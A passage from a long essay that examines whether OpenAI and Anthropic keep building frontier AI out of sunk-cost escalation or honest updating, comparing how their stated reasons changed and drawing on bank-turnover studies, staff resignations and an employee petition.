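A research director could cite the first change as a reason to continue, and a critic could cite the second as a reason to stop. The two figures apply to different decisions, the 8% to whether to try a ninth approach and the 17% to whether to build systems that will be safe only if some approach works.

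Baliga and Ely argue in *Mnemonomics* that past spending can also stand in for reasons that people have forgotten. Baliga explains in Quartz's *There's actually reason to throw good money after bad* that a new chief executive can see what a predecessor spent but not the strategic thinking behind it, and may reasonably infer that a capable predecessor had good reasons. The inference fails when better evidence is available. Steve Jobs, for example, scrapped most of Apple's products when he returned in 1997 because he had clear evidence of what wasn't working. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their reasons down, so their later leaders can check them directly and have little need to infer them from how much was spent.

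Uncertainty can be a reason to continue a project. Utilities that shut down a nuclear reactor have to dismantle or entomb it, and restarting is extremely expensive, so McAfee and colleagues suggest that managers who kept unprofitable reactors may have been sensibly preserving the option to run them later. A lab that left the frontier would also find it hard to return, because it would lose its researchers and fall behind within months. If its leaders expect to learn soon whether safety is achievable, they have some reason to wait before leaving. But waiting preserves a useful option only if they would leave if the news were bad, and the lab speeds up AI development while they wait. Working at a slower pace would preserve much of the option with less acceleration.

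Concern for reputation can favor either continuing or stopping. People invest more in a joint project if they trust their partners to finish it, so a reputation for persistence can make everyone better off. If Anthropic abandoned its mission soon after recruiting people to it, those people might not believe its next promise. But a lab that has promised to stop under certain conditions gains the same kind of trust by stopping when those conditions are met.

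Protecting a reputation can also benefit one person while harming others. In a model by Kanodia and two colleagues (1989), managers persist with a failing project because switching would reveal that they had judged it badly. Persisting is rational for the manager but bad for the firm. Doody argues that it is reasonable to want a plausible story of one's life in which one's earlier efforts were not wasted. That desire could justify finishing a dull novel, but it has no place in a calculation about risks to other people, which should count a reputation only where it changes how safe they are.

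Limits on money and time are the most practical of these reasons. A firm that has put most of its budget into one project can't afford to start another, so continuing becomes more attractive. A lab that wants to become a safety institute might find that only customers of frontier models will pay for the computers it needs. If powerful AI is two years away, a new institute may not have time to produce anything useful.

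The calculation includes what the lab can now do with its staff, models, lead and influence on governments, but not what it spent to get them. A good relationship with a regulator may be worth far more than an obsolete model, even if the relationship cost almost nothing and the model cost a billion dollars to train.

The lab should count these assets in favor of continuing only to the extent that they would improve safety more there than in their best use after leaving. Researchers can do safety work elsewhere, and a founder who leaves the industry may be a more believable witness before a legislature than one who still sells models.

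### Whether a worse developer would take the place

The benefit of holding a place at the frontier is the hardest term in the calculation to check, though it is the easiest to assert. It is also the most convenient for the lab, because leaders can agree that frontier AI is dangerous and still treat the danger as a reason to build it. Defenders are right that if a careful lab left, others would usually take its place. Companies with money, chips and ambition already exist, and customers who lost Claude would buy something else.

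In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, because two labs race less hard than three. If an equally careful newcomer replaces the lab that left, the chance returns to 75%. Suppose instead that a reckless newcomer would raise it to 85%, a figure invented for illustration. Leaving then lowers the chance of catastrophe unless the newcomer is more than about 69% likely to appear. Someone who argues for staying because another lab would fill the gap should therefore be able to say how likely that is and how much worse the replacement would be.

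The argument also depends on the size of the lab's lead. If the lab is only weeks ahead, others would build the same systems almost as soon without it, so leaving would barely slow development. But those others are then already at the frontier, and it is hard to see what the lab is denying them. The careful lab's presence at the frontier does not stop a reckless developer from joining it. A defender of the argument has to name something scarce that the lab keeps from others, such as chips, top researchers or a say when governments write rules.

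If the lab is a year ahead, its departure would move the frontier back to the next lab's level, and researchers might gain most of a year. A long lead also lets a lab slow down for months before anyone passes it, so it is a better reason to slow down than to continue at full speed.

The decision also depends on who would gain if a lab stopped. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a serious argument against all democratic countries stopping while authoritarian states continue, but a much weaker one against a single American lab leaving, because OpenAI and Google would remain and would probably take on many of its customers and researchers.

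The benefit of a lab holding its place depends on who would take what it gives up. Suppose half would go to equally careful developers, who add no risk, 40% to developers who would add 1 point of risk if they took everything, and 10% to one who would add 4 points if it did. The benefit is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8 points, a fifth of what it would be if the worst developer took everything, as people who make the replacement argument tend to imagine. Some of the lab's resources would almost certainly go to someone, though. Dubach puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power through 2028 at roughly $78 billion, and the owners of those data centres would look for other tenants.

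Another difficulty is that every lab can make the same argument about the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing for a prize that only the winner receives, where a catastrophe caused by either would ruin both. Each player compares deploying its system with letting the rival go first. It risks the same catastrophe either way, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, and both players deploy even when the expected result is negative.

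The damage from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if the catastrophe is equally likely whether the lab continues or leaves. If the chance is *p* when the lab continues and *q* when it leaves, and the damage is *D*, the difference in expected damage is (*p* − *q*) × *D*. If leaving lowers the chance by one percentage point, the difference is a hundredth of *D*, which is enormous for a global catastrophe. A lab leader who says "it will happen anyway" is claiming that the two chances are almost exactly equal, and needs better evidence for that than the existence of competitors.

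A defender of a careful lab may answer that other companies can replace its models more easily than its safety work. Many companies can train a larger model, but few would search millions of their own transcripts for misconduct and publish the results. The lab could therefore add a lot of safety while adding little acceleration. But each claim needs its own evidence, and the claim about acceleration becomes harder to believe once the lab has the best model in the world.

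Leaving might also change what the remaining labs do, and if all the labs are to stop, one has to stop first. If a company gave up billions of dollars because it had concluded that nobody could build the technology safely, its warning would be unusually credible. Legislators who discount warnings from companies that keep building might listen, and employees at other labs might ask why their own employer was continuing.

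The opposing view is that the warning would be news for a few weeks, after which the most cautious lab would be gone and the others would carry on. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, rejects the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If many developers race because they want to, one lab's exit is unlikely to change their behavior. Karnofsky isn't complacent, as he also thinks humanity is taking far more risk than it should, but he works for a company whose strategy depends on his being right about the other developers.

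A lab can learn something about this without closing. It can publicly offer to slow down by a stated amount if named rivals do the same and let outsiders verify it. If the rivals refuse even when verification is easy, that supports Karnofsky's view and strengthens the case for staying. If they accept, they were racing at least partly because of each other, and the lab's presence was one of the causes. An unverified promise would reveal much less, because in Gan's model any lab that agreed to slow down would gain by secretly speeding up again.

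## Examining how the stated reasons changed

A lab that reconsiders whether to continue, given its present situation, will often find a different reason for doing so than its founders had. The new reason can reflect good judgement, because facts change, or self-justification, if the leaders had already decided to continue and then looked for a reason. One test is to compare the lab's stated reasons with its course over time. If a reason fails and the lab replaces it without changing course, self-justification becomes more likely.

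The test works for ordinary decisions too. A couple buy a holiday cottage, saying the rent will cover the mortgage. Few tenants come, and the couple now say the cottage is for their children. The children lose interest, and the couple call it an investment. Each reason could be true, but it would help to know whether they mentioned the children before they bought the cottage, and whether a friend without one would buy it today as an investment.

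When a lab's leaders replace a failed reason with a new one, this is weaker evidence that they are justifying themselves if honest leaders could easily have found another reason too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the leaders are justifying themselves. Suppose also that, when a reason fails, self-justifying leaders find a new one 90% of the time, while honest leaders find a sound new one 40% of the time and otherwise change course. One replacement raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 36%, and three raise it to 74%. But a good policy can have several true reasons from the start, and new facts can supply more. If honest leaders would have another sound reason 80% of the time, three replacements raise the estimate only to 26%.

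Judging each new reason tells an observer more than counting how often the reasons changed. A new reason is more believable if the lab gave it before the old one failed, or if it stops the lab from doing something it would like to do. It is also more believable if the leaders say openly that the old reason no longer holds, because this shows they have at least noticed. Some reasons only appear to change because people tell investors, recruits and legislators different parts of the same case.

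### OpenAI's need for money

OpenAI said in December 2015 that being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" would help it focus on benefiting people. This was more a reason to trust OpenAI, rather than Google, to build advanced AI than a reason to build it. In March 2019 OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

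The facts had changed in between. In May 2018, OpenAI researchers reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Donations were not going to keep up with that growth. OpenAI gave its reason openly and outsiders could check it, so the change looks like honest updating. But the public learned of it late. Emails released through Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's leaders were already negotiating over a for-profit company in 2017.

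The cost of training explains why OpenAI needed investors to stay at the frontier, but not why it should have stayed there after giving up the independence that was supposed to make it trustworthy. Its leaders could have concluded that a non-profit was unable to compete, and worked on the safety of smaller models instead.

The cap on returns partly replaced that lost independence, and in May 2025 Altman told staff that OpenAI would drop the cap too. He explained that it had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. He gave the old reason and said what had changed, as outsiders should want. The non-profit was also to keep control of the company. Still, OpenAI has now twice weakened its protection against investors' interests, and it kept building frontier models both times.

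### Gradual release as a safety method

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It then released larger and larger versions until November. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, a much bigger successor, saying that commercial products would help fund its mission and that it would learn from real use how to deploy later systems safely. By 2023 Altman was presenting gradual release mainly as a safety method that gives people and governments time to adapt to each system and lets the lab correct mistakes while they are small.

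In his 2026 principles, Altman calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but says it led OpenAI to discover gradual release, which he counts among the most important things it has figured out. It is good that he admits the error, but the error was too much caution, and correcting it allowed OpenAI to release more, so it was easy to admit. Saying that OpenAI had released some model too early would be better evidence that its leaders can draw unwelcome conclusions from their own record.

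OpenAI gave the safety reason in 2020, alongside the commercial one, so it did not invent it later to excuse ChatGPT. It is harder to say which releases the safety reason would rule out. If society needs time with each model, a lab should wait longer between models when people are struggling to adapt. A release can also spur rivals and bring the next advance sooner, as Google's hurried response to ChatGPT suggests, and society may find ten small advances in five years harder to absorb than five larger ones in ten. Altman accepts that adaptation "requires time", but he sets no minimum time between models.

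### Unused computing power and the drive for more chips

In a February 2023 essay on planning for AGI, Altman gave another reason for building it early, which was to reduce the danger of what researchers call a compute overhang. This is a large stock of computing power already in place when someone works out how to build a much more capable system. The developer could immediately run the new system at enormous scale, and AI's abilities would jump. If developers reach that point while chips are scarce, they have to wait for factories to make more, which gives everyone else longer to react. Altman thought early development followed by slow growth was probably the safest combination. He also wrote that the leading labs might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models.

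Less than two years later, in January 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate, a plan to help end the scarcity by investing $500 billion over four years in American data centres. Their stated reasons were jobs, economic benefits and American leadership in AI. In the 2026 principles, Altman attributes "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity, which he thinks requires a great deal of AI infrastructure and much lower costs.

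Chips can be part of an overhang even when they are in use, because a lab can move them from serving customers to running a new system. A defender can reply that no computing power lies idle if a lab puts every new data centre to work as soon as it opens, but this doesn't prevent the lab from reassigning chips after a breakthrough. Suppose a lab trains its best model on 20 units of computing power and serves customers with another 80. If it discovers a much better method, it can use up to 100 units to run it. If the lab had first grown to 1,000 units, it could use up to ten times as much.

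The 2023 argument therefore counts against the later spending, and it is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of a reason that disappeared when it became inconvenient. Altman may have concluded that an overhang was less dangerous than he had thought, or that other companies would build the data centres anyway. Either would be a respectable reason to change his mind, but he gives neither in the principles and does not mention the overhang.

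### The principles of April 2026

Altman published five principles on 26 April 2026: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named them as the principles that guide its work. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) counts twelve mentions of artificial general intelligence in the 2018 Charter and two in the new text. The arguments Altman left out matter more than this word count, which is a crude measure partly because he also writes of "superintelligence" and "truly general AI".

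The Charter's argument that OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects on society is gone, as is its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The nearest replacement is Altman's statement that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the old promise and could include a pause, but he doesn't say what would trigger it. He gives more space to gradual deployment, which he now presents as part of a wider effort to help society learn to handle each level of AI before the next.

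The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* treats the principles partly as a defence of OpenAI's business decisions. This is plainly right about computing power, since Altman brings up things OpenAI does that "look weird" in order to explain them. But democratization and empowerment have been among OpenAI's reasons since 2015. An original reason has outlasted several others, as one would expect if the policy had more than one true reason from the start.

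Altman also promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Yet he never mentions the Charter, so readers have to find it and compare the two texts themselves. He explains the changes only in general terms, saying that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world and must be ready to update its positions. OpenAI explained itself much better when it turned to investors in 2019.

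### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

The dispute over whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier is about what Dario Amodei told people in private and implied in public. Critics have not produced a published promise by the company to do so.

According to someone who read a post of his that is no longer online, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In Branwen's account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, waiting for another company to raise the standard first. A critic of Anthropic has reported that another early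 investor got the same impression.

These accounts agree but are not fully independent, since Branwen described the conversation about a year and a half later, after Moskovitz had spoken up. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, recalled that before joining he never had the impression that Anthropic would refuse to advance the state of the art. He had understood its strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the purpose of safety. When someone raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees at a social event, they reportedly said that holding back might have been a priority for a time but was never an explicit commitment.

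A listener could reasonably conclude from Amodei's public remarks that Anthropic meant to follow rather than lead, but he did not promise that it would never lead. On a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations' models, and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that followed ChatGPT, but that "once the ecosystem had changed" it did a lot to stay on the frontier. He was giving a reason for moving closer to the front, namely that another company had already started the race.

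In a 2023 presentation that leaked to the press, Anthropic made a more ambitious prediction to investors, that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This may be consistent with the private assurances, though some critics think one of the two must have been untrue. Branwen's version of the assurances would let Anthropic train the best model and hold it back, and "anyone" may have meant newcomers rather than OpenAI. But few investors would put in billions of dollars on the understanding that the company would never sell a better product than its main competitor.

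The dispute became public when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that the largest version outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. One critic argued that Anthropic had misled people, either by suggesting earlier that it would not push the frontier or by overstating Claude 3's performance. Others replied that Claude 3 did not do much better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and did worse than a newer version of it. The release alone is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had dropped a policy of staying behind the frontier. Later Claude models did take the lead, so if Anthropic ever had such a policy, it no longer does.

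Hubinger, giving the company's side at the time, wrote that its strategy had become more definite and now centred on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, he wrote, Anthropic would make commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then build and release models only within those limits. This replaced a limit on Anthropic's position relative to other labs with a limit on how dangerous its own models could be. A lab can keep to the second limit and still speed up a race, which was the subject of the reported assurances. Some readers of the policy had assumed that both limits applied.

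Amodei very probably left some people with the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Even a commenter who defended the company agreed that it had benefited from this impression among people concerned about AI risk. Nobody outside those conversations can tell whether he made a promise, described a plan that later changed, or said something vague that listeners took as reassurance, which is a reason to ask for assurances in writing.

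### The claim that the strategy has "always been" the same

In October 2026 Amodei replied at length to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy "has always been" a race to the top, and that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He said he had learned this lesson repeatedly.

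On a close reading, he claims that the race to the top has always been the strategy, but that he learned how much the frontier matters. He is in effect admitting that his beliefs changed, though he doesn't say when, or what he believed before. "Always" is too strong for the written record, because Anthropic's argument in *Core views* relied much more on the needs of safety research than on changing what rivals do.

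Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, describes a larger change in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see a push towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024 and so knows the early years second-hand, but the letter does suggest that some people inside the company thought its strategy had changed.

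Amodei's emphasis changed as Anthropic's position did, which is awkward for the company. He spoke of the merits of not racing ahead while its models trailed OpenAI's, and now that they have led, he stresses how much influence comes from being in front. Calvin's list also includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei accepts the company could have handled better.

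Amodei may simply have learned from experience, since Anthropic has been both behind and ahead of its rivals and can compare the two. If so, he should be able to name precautions that rivals ignored while Anthropic trailed and copied once it led. The spread of safety frameworks, the best-documented case of Anthropic's influence, does little to support this explanation because it began while Anthropic's models were behind.

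The new reason also restricts Anthropic less than the old one would have. Under a policy of releasing only second-best models, anyone could catch a violation by comparing Claude with its strongest rival. If the aim is influence, Anthropic can gain it either by releasing a strong model, which puts it in front, or by delaying one, which sets an example, so an outsider can no longer say in advance which releases the strategy would forbid. Anthropic does still hold models back. Amodei's reply cites a delay to its Mythos model, which *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) puts at four months.

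One of Anthropic's reasons has hardly changed. Its constitution for Claude, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), still bases the company's "calculated bet" on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Altman used a similar premise in his 2015 email to Musk. This counts against the charge that the labs use whatever argument is convenient. But evidence can hardly confirm or refute that premise, so the labs would probably have kept it whether or not it was true.

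The commercial argument for being ahead has also stayed the same. In October 2026 Anthropic filed the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have legal reasons to describe business risks at length in these filings, so the wording may be exaggerated. Still, the message resembles that of the leaked 2023 presentation. If the commercial argument stayed the same while the main safety argument moved from research to influence, an outsider can fairly ask which of them drives the company's decisions.

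### The changes side by side

The first Anthropic row in the table is based on private remarks that other people reported. The other rows are based on what the labs or their leaders published or told staff.

| Lab and date | Old reason | New reason | What had happened in between | Did the lab acknowledge the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Freedom from financial return keeps it focused on benefiting people | It needs billions, and a cap on returns protects the mission | Training had become far more expensive | Yes, though two years after private talks began |
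| OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | Hold back a model that people might misuse | Releasing models gradually is itself a safety method | It saw less harm from GPT-2 than it had feared, and began selling access to its models | Yes, and it calls the old worry misplaced |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2026 | Build early, while computing power is scarce, to avoid a sudden jump | Plentiful computing power brings prosperity | ChatGPT succeeded and OpenAI planned vast data centres | Not in the 2026 principles |
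| OpenAI, 2025 | A cap on returns protects the mission | Ordinary shares suit a field with many competitors | Rivals multiplied and OpenAI needed more capital | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | It must be on the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects | It should spread AI widely and help society adapt in steps | It became a mass-market company | Partly: it says principles may change but does not mention the Charter |
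| Anthropic, 2022 to 2024 | Release only second-best models, to avoid feeding a race | Build and release within the limits of its safety policy | ChatGPT started a race, and Anthropic published its policy and raised billions | No: staff said there had been no explicit commitment |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | Safety research needs frontier models | Influence on rivals is far stronger from the frontier | Claude models took the lead | Partly: Amodei calls it a lesson but says the strategy was always the same |

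### Honest updating or self-justification

Nearly every row reflects real events. Training became far more expensive, and ChatGPT set off a race that Anthropic had not started. Leaders who kept their reasons from 2015 or 2022 despite these changes would have been stubborn, a fault that escalation researchers warn about. Amodei has also announced a change of mind plainly. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the previous few months he had "become convinced" that labs must improve their models more slowly, and he explained why.

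In every row, the lab kept building at the frontier. When a reason failed, neither lab publicly treated the failure as a point against its strategy. OpenAI was most open about changes it could hardly have hidden, such as a new corporate structure, and said least about the arguments it had stopped making. People justifying an earlier decision would behave in much the same way as people who were right to continue and saw no need to go over old arguments in public.

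The evidence suggests that OpenAI's turn to investors reflected honest updating, at least about what frontier research would cost. Its case for spending on computing power looks slightly more like self-justification, because its old argument weighed against the new spending and Altman dropped that argument without saying why. The difference is only slight because the argument was a short passage in a 2023 essay and may never have influenced what OpenAI did.

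The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's new reason was an honest judgment or an excuse. Its leaders' attitude to leading changed, and the new reason became prominent at about the time the old one stopped fitting the facts. But ChatGPT could have led people who were judging honestly to change their reasons in the same way, and Amodei gave that explanation in 2023, before Claude led anything. Internal papers from 2022 to 2024 would reveal more than any further public statement. A board member could ask for them and check whether the leaders ever treated staying behind as a real option, and when they first argued that leading would give them more influence. If they made that argument, with evidence, while Claude was still behind, it was probably not an excuse for having taken the lead.

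## Comparing founders, later staff and people who left

Most outsiders will never see the internal documents that could show whether a lab's reasons are honest, but they can compare people who have seen much the same evidence and have different things to lose. Founders chose the strategy and usually own a large part of the company. Later staff did not choose it, but they may own valuable shares. Independent researchers are not responsible for the choice and have no financial stake in it.

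Later staff can have a lot of money at stake. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. That is about five times investors' valuation of the company in February 2026. An engineer who received $1 million in shares that month would hold roughly $5 million at the new price, or somewhat less if Anthropic had issued more shares since.

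Founders may believe in a lab's strategy more than outsiders do for at least four reasons. They may be escalating their commitment, protecting their wealth, or acting on knowledge that outsiders don't have, or they may have founded the lab because they already believed in the strategy. The table shows what an observer should expect to see in each case.

| Source of the confidence | Founders | Later staff | People who left | Informed outsiders |
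|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | They discount bad news the most, however few shares they hold | They discount it less than founders with similar shareholdings | They grow more critical after leaving, when they have less to defend | They give bad news its full weight |
| Financial interest | They defend the strategy in proportion to their shares | They do the same, including recent recruits with large grants | They grow more critical once they sell or give up their shares | They lean neither way unless they have money in AI |
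| Selection of believers | They were this confident before they founded the lab | They were confident before they joined | They had doubts before they left, and leaving changes little | They started out more doubtful, but the same news moves them about as far |
| Better inside information | They can point to facts that outsiders lack | They agree with founders if they have seen the same facts | They keep the insiders' view of what they saw | They move towards the insiders' view when someone shows them the facts |

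Founders are more confident than outsiders in all four cases, so their confidence alone does not show what causes it. Comparing people who differ in one respect is more useful. A founder and an early employee with similar shareholdings differ mainly in responsibility, while two employees who joined in the same month with very different share grants differ mainly in money.

### Managers who inherited someone else's decision

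The responsibility effect is unreliable in the laboratory, but a few researchers have looked for it in real companies by studying what happens when a new person takes over. Banks are convenient to study because they have to record when they give up on a loan. A bank first makes a provision, setting aside money for loans it expects to lose, and later writes off the loans it no longer hopes to recover.

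In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. They expected new senior managers to be more willing to admit that their predecessors' loans had failed, and executive turnover did predict both provisions for loan losses and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so the banks were probably not simply dismissing managers because of bad loans.

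But new managers have their own interest in admitting losses early, because they can blame their predecessor and will look better later if the loans recover. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, separated this motive from honesty by studying India's government-owned banks, whose chief executives must retire at a fixed age regardless of the bank's performance. Across 79 changes of chief executive, the newcomers raised provisions relative to income by 8.5% in their first quarter. Lending fell by 7% during the transition year.

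The banks' share prices fell by 1.7%, relative to expectations, in the three days around the first results. In earlier studies, investors were pleased when new chief executives revealed losses that their predecessors had hidden, so the fall suggests that something else was happening here. The drop in lending also didn't come from cutting off failing borrowers whom the previous chief executive had kept lending to. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the new chief executives were protecting themselves against risks they could not yet assess. A new head of an AI lab who called the founders' strategy reckless might have a similar motive.

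*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) offers better evidence of a bias because it studies sunk costs that varied by chance. In some mergers, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the agreement and the completion of the deal, the buyer pays more for the same business, and the extra cost is unrelated to how good the business is or how much the chief executive believed in it. Buyers at the 75th percentile of these chance cost changes later sold the business at a rate 8 to 9% lower than buyers at the 25th percentile. Market movements that did not change the price had no such effect.

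The effect shrank by 30 to 50% after the chief executive who had made the deal stepped down. This suggests that part of the bias came from that person, but at least half of it remained under the successor. Guenzel notes that chief executives may also be responding to sunk-cost thinking by other people, such as board members. If labs are similar, replacing the founders would reduce any such bias but not eliminate it.

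Founders of companies are a closer match for the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Reinvestment decisions by entrepreneurs* (1993), McCarthy, Schoorman and Cooper found that owners who had started their firms were more likely to expand them than owners who had bought theirs. This fits escalation, but people who start firms may be more ambitious to begin with, and expanding a firm is often a good decision. The study therefore can't separate escalation from the tendency of people who already believe in a venture to start one, the distinction that matters most for the labs.

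Nobody can yet compare a chief executive with a successor at OpenAI or Anthropic, as the study of 132 banks did with bank executives, because Altman and Amodei still run the labs. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, before a successor had time to review earlier decisions. The remaining evidence is what individuals have said, which is much weaker than the bank study.

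### Two resignations from Anthropic

Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years, first training models to use computers and then leading an internal research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. In a letter to former colleagues that November, Zarkesh argued that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it becomes to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds.

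According to Zarkesh, the same incentive affects individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm, and each sign that a rival shares their concerns makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Zarkesh had doubts while at Anthropic, but writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

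That is what one would expect from someone who no longer needed to justify an earlier choice. But Zarkesh joined in 2024 and did not choose the strategy, so founding responsibility can't explain the motivated reasoning. Pride in one's own work or the value of one's shares could. Zarkesh also spent the next three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and members of the media. Those people have biases too, and some of the change may have come from moving from one like-minded group to another.

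Zarkesh is more credible for giving Anthropic a great deal of credit. In the letter, Zarkesh praises the company for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and doesn't call for it to close. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has probably made the world worse so far by speeding up the race and making cooperation harder, but is now extraordinarily well placed to help.

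In the letter, Zarkesh praised OpenAI for publishing its pretraining record without any assurance that rivals would respond, and worried that Anthropic would find it hard to trust competitors. Eight days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve. This is some evidence that Anthropic can return a friendly gesture, though accepting a limit on its models would be a much harder test.

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had considered Anthropic more cautious, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, but he came to condemn both companies. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He believed people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He argued that nobody should try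 to solve alignment in a hurry without extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. His criticism is therefore hard to explain by money, and people who give up a lot to say something usually believe it. But his sacrifice doesn't show that he is right about the strategy. Founders have made sacrifices too, such as holding back the first Claude.

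His move between labs is also evidence about whether only the execution was at fault. He left a lab he found less careful for one he found more careful, and saw the same race at both. Like a lapse that recurs under different leaders, this suggests that the problem lies in the premise. But this is one person's experience, and he had joined Anthropic only earlier that year.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press but express them in private. If so, Anthropic's leaders are not fooling themselves about the danger, which makes one version of the escalation charge less plausible. For the charge to hold, they would have to be wrong that other developers would handle the danger worse, which is the belief Zarkesh singles out.

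### Employees who signed a petition and stayed

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow automated AI development at all the leading companies together. The number of signatures passed 1,200 that month, according to Axios, and Nolan later put it above 1,300.

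Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed it, along with many people who joined much later. So did John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who left and is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. Founders, later staff and someone who left therefore agreed on a sentence about slowing down. If founders were refusing to see any sign of danger, we would expect few of them to have signed.

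But signing the statement did not require anyone to admit a mistake. It attributes the problem to competition between companies and countries, and to a lack of tools for slowing everyone at once. A founder can accept all of that and still think founding the lab was right. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and companies rarely help write a statement that faults their own strategy. The statement is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common inside the labs, but it is weak evidence about escalation, because people who were escalating their commitment could have signed it as readily as people who were not.

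The signatories also seem to have wanted different things. Schulman hoped labs would begin designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved. In his comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI did not call for labs to act before others. He wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depended on coordination.

Some of the best-informed people at Anthropic agree with much of what Coxon said and have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, Nolan reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies keep building AI because of commercial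 pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with the theory that money controls what insiders say, because Hubinger and Marks made them while their employer was preparing a stock market listing, when staff had strong financial reasons to stay quiet. They are also hard to reconcile with a simple theory of self-justification. Under that theory, founders and long-serving staff might be expected to play down the danger, but Marks reports the opposite.

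However, Anthropic was founded on the belief that AI is dangerous, so its leaders can become more frightened and more committed at the same time. Their worry does not threaten the founding decision in the way that a bad loan threatens the banker who approved it. A high estimate of the risk is therefore not proof of an open mind. Founders would give better evidence of one if they said publicly that a competitor had become about as careful as they were, or that Anthropic had sped up AI more than they had expected.

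The estimates don't suggest that insiders know of some reassuring fact. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is at least as high. Insiders may still have other information that supports the strategy, for example if they have seen rivals behave recklessly in private, but then someone should be able to describe what they saw.

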